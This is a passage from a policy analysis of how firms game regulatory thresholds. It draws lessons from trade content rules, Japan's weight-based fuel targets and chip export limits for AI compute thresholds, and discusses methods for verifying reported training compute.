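| India's solar rule | Developers bought exempt thin film | Restructuring | Rule extended to every technology | Gap closed; WTO ruled against India |
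| Britain's film quota | Distributors commissioned very cheap films | Restructuring | Minimum labour cost, extra credit for dearer films | Fewer and costlier films |
| France's radio quota | Stations repeated a few hits | Restructuring | Limit on credit for the top ten songs | Twenty songs can still fill the quota |
| Brazil's wind turbine loans | Makers relied on towers and blades; some built no factory | Restructuring, broken promises, perhaps false reporting | List of production steps, with inspections | New factories; advanced parts still came from abroad |
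| US clean energy bonus | Developers could not get suppliers' costs | No gaming shown | Fixed percentages | Less paperwork; values need updating |
| US chip limits | Nvidia slowed its chips' links, then their arithmetic | Restructuring | Density limit, later a memory limit | Chips just under the 2023 limits; 2026 limits too new to judge |
| EU's 10^25 line | No public dispute | None known | Power to designate models below the line | Untested |
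| California's 10^26 line | Better algorithms put powerful models below it | Drift | Proposed 10^25 line | Undecided |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | The team reportedly got far less | Broken promise | Proposed monthly audited reports | Undecided |

Most of these responses were lawful, and many were open. An audit would not have stopped them, because the quota quickies were real British films and Nvidia's A800 met the published limits. The table has few cases of false reporting, possibly because successful false reports go undetected. Some fixes also created new problems. Britain's extra film credits added new notches, and the 2023 chip limits did not cover memory bandwidth.

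### Why firms gather at a cutoff

Suppose a law imposes a duty on the developer of any model trained with more than T operations, and complying costs F. A developer that planned to use slightly more, x operations, can cut the run back to T. It gains from doing so if

F > L(x − T),

where L is what the developer loses by training a smaller model, after subtracting the money it saves on chips.

A developer that had already chosen the most profitable size for its training run loses almost nothing by cutting it slightly, because the last operations it planned to buy were barely worth their price. The loss grows roughly with the square of the cut. The table assumes a threshold of 10^26 operations, a duty that costs $2 million, and a loss of $20,000 times the square of the number of percentage points by which the planned run exceeds the threshold.

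| Planned run | Loss from cutting it to 10^26 | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 × 10^26 | $80,000 | cut |
| 1.05 × 10^26 | $500,000 | cut |
| 1.10 × 10^26 | $2,000,000 | either |
| 1.15 × 10^26 | $4,500,000 | keep the run and comply |

The notch produces a cluster of models at the threshold and a gap of up to 10% above it. Halving the cost of the duty narrows the gap only to about 7%, so even a light duty can produce some bunching. Under a content rule, the firm instead raises its percentage to the minimum if that saves more in tariffs than it costs.

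Firms will change the reported figure in whatever way hurts them least. A developer gives up some performance by training a smaller model, but nothing by choosing a lower estimate of chip utilisation. If the estimate is false, the developer risks a penalty. But if auditors caught one false figure in ten, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the savings from avoiding a duty that costs $2 million, unless the developer also feared the scandal. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

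A regulator can reduce gaming by making cosmetic changes harder, reducing how much the rules change at the cutoff, or checking the figures more often.

### Japan's heavier cars

Japan has set fuel-economy targets since 1979, and the targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the schedule that applied until 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car weighing 1,519 kilograms but only 10.5 for one weighing 1,520. Companies had to meet the average of their cars' targets, weighted by sales, so adding one kilogram to one model could let a company sell less efficient cars elsewhere in its range.

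Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram groups and fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the steps to estimate how many cars would otherwise have had each weight. They found 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted at 1,520 kilograms, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved too. This pattern is hard to explain without gaming, since few buyers can have wanted a car that weighed exactly 1,520 kilograms.

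Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers added weight to about 10% of versions, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the added weight worked against the rule's aim. They are also more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. An extra 110 kilograms raises the chance that a car is involved in a death during its lifetime by about 0.02 percentage points. At $9.3 million per life, the added risk costs $2,026 per affected car. Japan buys about 5 million new cars a year, so if one in ten is affected, the total is about $1.0 billion a year. This calculation is rough because it counts only road deaths and assumes that the heavier versions sell as well as the others.

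The weight-based targets also had a benefit, because a heavy car would need a much larger improvement than a light one to meet a single flat target. In simulations by Ito and Sallee, this made the weight-based system more efficient than a flat target, although the added weight cancelled part of the gain. Letting companies trade credits under a flat target worked better than either.

Some AI rules also depend on a second quantity, such as American sales in the US export cap or the original model's compute in the EU's one-third test. Including this quantity helps the rule serve its purpose, but it gives firms another number to influence.

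### Fixed values and lists of steps

A regulator can make cosmetic changes harder by replacing the firm's own figures with default values, as the US did for solar farms. Firms then can't improve the result by adjusting their internal prices. But officials have to keep the values up to date and resist lobbying over them, and firms will still choose the cheapest purchases that meet the required percentage.

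An AI regulator could set default values for the figures that are hardest to check, such as chip utilisation. Suppose the developer in the EU example, with 3.54 million H100 chip-hours, claims 40% utilisation and reports 5.0 × 10^24 operations. If the regulator assumed 60% whenever records were poor, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24. Most developers would then have a reason to keep good records. But a developer that actually achieved 70% would be assigned a lower total if its records were poor, so the regulator would also need the power to demand records.

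Brazil's list of production steps was easier to inspect than a cost percentage. But it strengthened local suppliers that had no competitors, and manufacturers could still perform a listed step in its cheapest form. A law that requires a lab to run particular safety tests has the same strengths and weaknesses. An auditor can easily confirm that the lab ran a test, but not that the test was demanding.

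### Weights and totals

Weighted units stop firms from filling a quota with the cheapest items or filling a cap with the most powerful ones. But the regulator has to choose the weights, and firms can then use less of what the weights count and add more of what the weights leave out, as Nvidia did with the H20's memory.

Weights resist manipulation better when they rise smoothly. Britain's 1938 film credits jumped when labour costs reached fixed levels. Total processing performance rises smoothly, because a chip that is 1% faster counts for 1% more, but the cutoffs that officials apply to it still create notches.

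Combining revenue across affiliates and compute across training stages prevents a company from splitting its activity into pieces that each fall below a limit. Under SB 53, three affiliates with $200 million each in revenue count as one $600 million company, which is over the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The definitions quoted by the California Department of Technology likewise add compute from later training to that of the original run.

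Such totals require records from every stage of a model's development, which a company that builds on another's model may not have. The rule also gives a lab a reason to move work outside its corporate group, for example by buying training data or research from an independent firm.

### Tests joined by "and" or "or"

If a law applies only to firms that meet two tests, a firm can escape it by failing whichever is easier to fail. Nvidia did this under the 2022 chip rule by slowing only the links between its chips. A 2023 US executive order also used two tests. It required reports on computing clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A cluster with the computing power of 101,000 H100s would not have had to be reported if its network was slower than 100 gigabits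 per second.

If a law joins its tests with "or", so that meeting any one of them triggers regulation, a firm has to avoid them all. This makes the law harder to evade, but it also covers more harmless firms. The effects are reversed for a rule that grants a benefit. A carmaker that may qualify under either the build-down or the net cost formula will choose the easier one, and requiring it to pass both removes that choice.

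Legislators sometimes join two thresholds with "and" to protect small developers. The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. The developer would have calculated that cost at average market prices for cloud computing, so it could not have avoided the rule by assigning a low internal price to its own chips.

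But a cost test weakens as computing gets cheaper. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, $10 million bought about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. If prices halve every two years, the same amount buys about 5.7 × 10^25 four years later. The bill also raised the $10 million threshold with inflation, which would have exempted slightly more computing each year.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of size: company valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, training compute and AI staff. It also requires that the company control systems with frontier capabilities. Measures this different are hard to manipulate together, but officials would have to check all of them, and capabilities are much harder to assess than revenue.

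### Smaller steps

Graduated duties reduce the jump at each threshold. Suppose lawmakers replace the $2 million duty in the earlier example with four duties of $500,000, at thresholds spaced well apart. A developer will then cut a run by at most five percentage points instead of ten. Because there are four thresholds, about twice as many developers cut their runs, but their average loss falls by three quarters. The total loss from gaming therefore halves, if planned runs are spread evenly and the same loss formula applies at each threshold.

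Japan's newer fuel schedule is partial evidence for this. Its steps were mostly 110 to 120 kilograms wide instead of 250. For ordinary cars, Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers added 50 to 92 kilograms at the new steps, compared with 52 to 147 at the old ones. Their method assumes that a car moves up by at most one step, so narrower steps automatically produce lower estimates.

Graduated duties also make a law more complicated, since each level needs its own definition and its own checks.

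### Discretion and revision

The EU combines a fixed threshold with official discretion, so a developer that stops just below the threshold can't be sure it has avoided the rules that apply above it. Discretion also leaves developers less certain and creates more work for officials, and it gives developers a reason to present selective test results or understate their models' capabilities.

A simulation suggests that this kind of backstop is worth having. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) modelled markets of 80 firms that learned which compliance strategies paid best and copied successful competitors. The table shows the share of firms just inside the legal line and the average consumer harm, measured on the model's own scale.

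| Rule | Firms just inside the line | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear, with routine updates | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear, with updates, random variation in audits and a check on outcomes | 38.0% | 0.177 |

The outcome check allowed the regulator to act when it saw signs of harm, even if the firm was within the limit. This check accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of runs, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation in audits raised harm only to 0.179. The firms' costs and the harm from each strategy were assumed, so these figures are not estimates for any real industry. The simulation can show only that such behaviour follows from plausible assumptions.

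Scheduled revision deals with drift better than with bunching. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on proposals for California, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. Neither the EU nor California has a formula for automatically updating its figure. SB 1047 would have protected against delay by keeping the old definition in force until the state agency wrote a new one, even if the agency missed the 2027 deadline.

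Revising a threshold also creates incentives. Japan set each new fuel-economy target above the efficiency of the best car then on sale in its weight class, excluding hybrids and other alternative designs. A manufacturer that built a more efficient car could face a harder target later. If an AI threshold were tied to the largest reported model, developers might have a reason to report high figures, because a higher threshold would exempt their other models. Frequent revisions also make it harder to plan a training run that takes months.

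### California's three criteria

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. The table applies these criteria to five possible tests.

| Test | Clear before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually | Fairly, if the law says what counts | Not well |
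| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, with audited accounts |
| Training cost at market prices | Usually | Fairly | The price, but not the amount of computing |
| Capability | No | No | Partly, with access to the model |
| Official designation | No | Yes, after the decision | Yes, if officials publish it |

Revenue does best, although it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. None of the three criteria covers whether a developer could change the number without changing the risk. Early, simple rules may make bunching easier, since a developer has to know where the line is to stop just below it. The law separately calls for definitions that track the frontier and, where this fits its purposes, match any federal definition. The department will therefore have to weigh convenience against accuracy, which probably favours a combination of tests.

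### Checking reported compute

Training compute does worst on outside verification. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' reports and had no independent technical way to check them. An auditor needs to know whether the reported compute total for a declared training run is right, whether there were undeclared runs, and whether the developer has undisclosed chips. The table summarises Ansari's assessment of four sources of evidence.

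| Evidence | What it can show | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours by customer | Privately owned chips; customers who use several clouds | Usable now |
| Automatic classification of jobs | Which jobs look like AI training | No systematic tests against deliberate disguise | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Electricity data | Large, steady computing loads | Cannot separate AI from climate models, for example | Usable now for rough detection |
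| Meters on the chips | Operations performed | No working prototype | Needs research |

Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but when training jobs are rare, most of the jobs a classifier flags can be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 19 jobs that are AI training and 49 that are not. Investigators could use these flags to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

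Meters would measure operations directly, so auditors would no longer depend on a developer's utilisation figure. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and they offer little protection against tampering. Ansari cites one estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Had work started in April 2026, secure meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

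Auditors may be able to check a declared run sooner by repeating parts of it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick "fingerprints" of a model's behaviour during training with occasional replays of parts of the training. If 5% of the recorded segments were false and replaying a false segment always exposed it, 60 random replays would catch the developer about 95% of the time.

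Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and found that it added little work for the developer. Even the largest of these models would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold, so the method still needs to be tested on much larger runs.

Digital signatures show only that no one has altered a report since the developer signed it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI documentation, points out that outsiders still have to confirm that the report was true when it was signed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give auditors raw evidence to compare with the developer's account, but the proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

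Finding those chips is a separate task. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced only 15% of leading AI chips to specific buildings, though it searched only large sites and a wider search would find more. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who might report them.

Employees can reveal what technical checks miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for whistleblower protection partly because most information about AI developers comes from the developers themselves. It also supports independent evaluators, and notes that companies' terms of service often discourage outsiders from testing models. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of whistleblower reports.

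California is also building an auditing profession through two recent laws, described in the Governor's November announcement. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law removes the need for access to the underlying records.

### Where trade and AI rules differ

Trade rules usually set a minimum that earns a benefit, while most compute rules set a level that triggers obligations. Carmakers therefore want to report a higher number and AI developers a lower one. An importer has to come forward with evidence, because it loses the tariff preference if it can't document the required content. But a developer that reports nothing looks the same as one whose models are all below the threshold, so an AI regulator has to search for missing reports as well as check the ones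 it receives.

A carmaker can pay the tariff instead of meeting a content rule, which is why a stricter rule can reduce regional production. An AI developer can't lawfully pay to avoid a safety law, although it may treat a small fine as a cost of business or stay out of the market. Ito and Sallee cite a study of the US Clean Air Act which found that firms moved to counties with weaker rules but apparently did not shrink to qualify for an exemption. AI developers might similarly train or release models where rules are weaker. That would be harder under a law like the EU's, which applies to any model on the European market, than under one that depends on where the training takes place.

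The most important difference between compute thresholds and content rules is that cutting compute may reduce the danger itself, as Heim and Koessler argue, whereas relabelling a car part doesn't change the car. A cluster of models just below a threshold could therefore reflect real cuts. This favours compute as a metric, but only when developers reduce compute while using the same algorithm. Leaving some synthetic data out of the count changes only the reported figure, as relabelling a part does.

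A compute share is like a content percentage in that a lab can change both the numerator and the denominator. Experience with content rules for car parts is therefore more relevant to a minimum share of compute for safety research than to an absolute limit on training compute.

AI regulators will also have less data. Ito and Sallee could see bunching because Japan had more than a thousand versions of cars on sale each year. Kumar and Manning forecast that only 77 models would be above the EU's threshold at the end of 2026. With so few models, a handful just below a threshold could easily be there by chance, and regulators would need records of individual training runs to find out.

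Mistakes may also do far more harm under AI rules than under trade rules. If customs officers wrongly accept a car as North American, the government loses some duty, but a regulator that wrongly leaves a dangerous model outside a safety law may learn of the error only after someone has been hurt. That is a reason to accept more false alarms in AI rules and to give officials a way to act on dangerous models that fall below the threshold.
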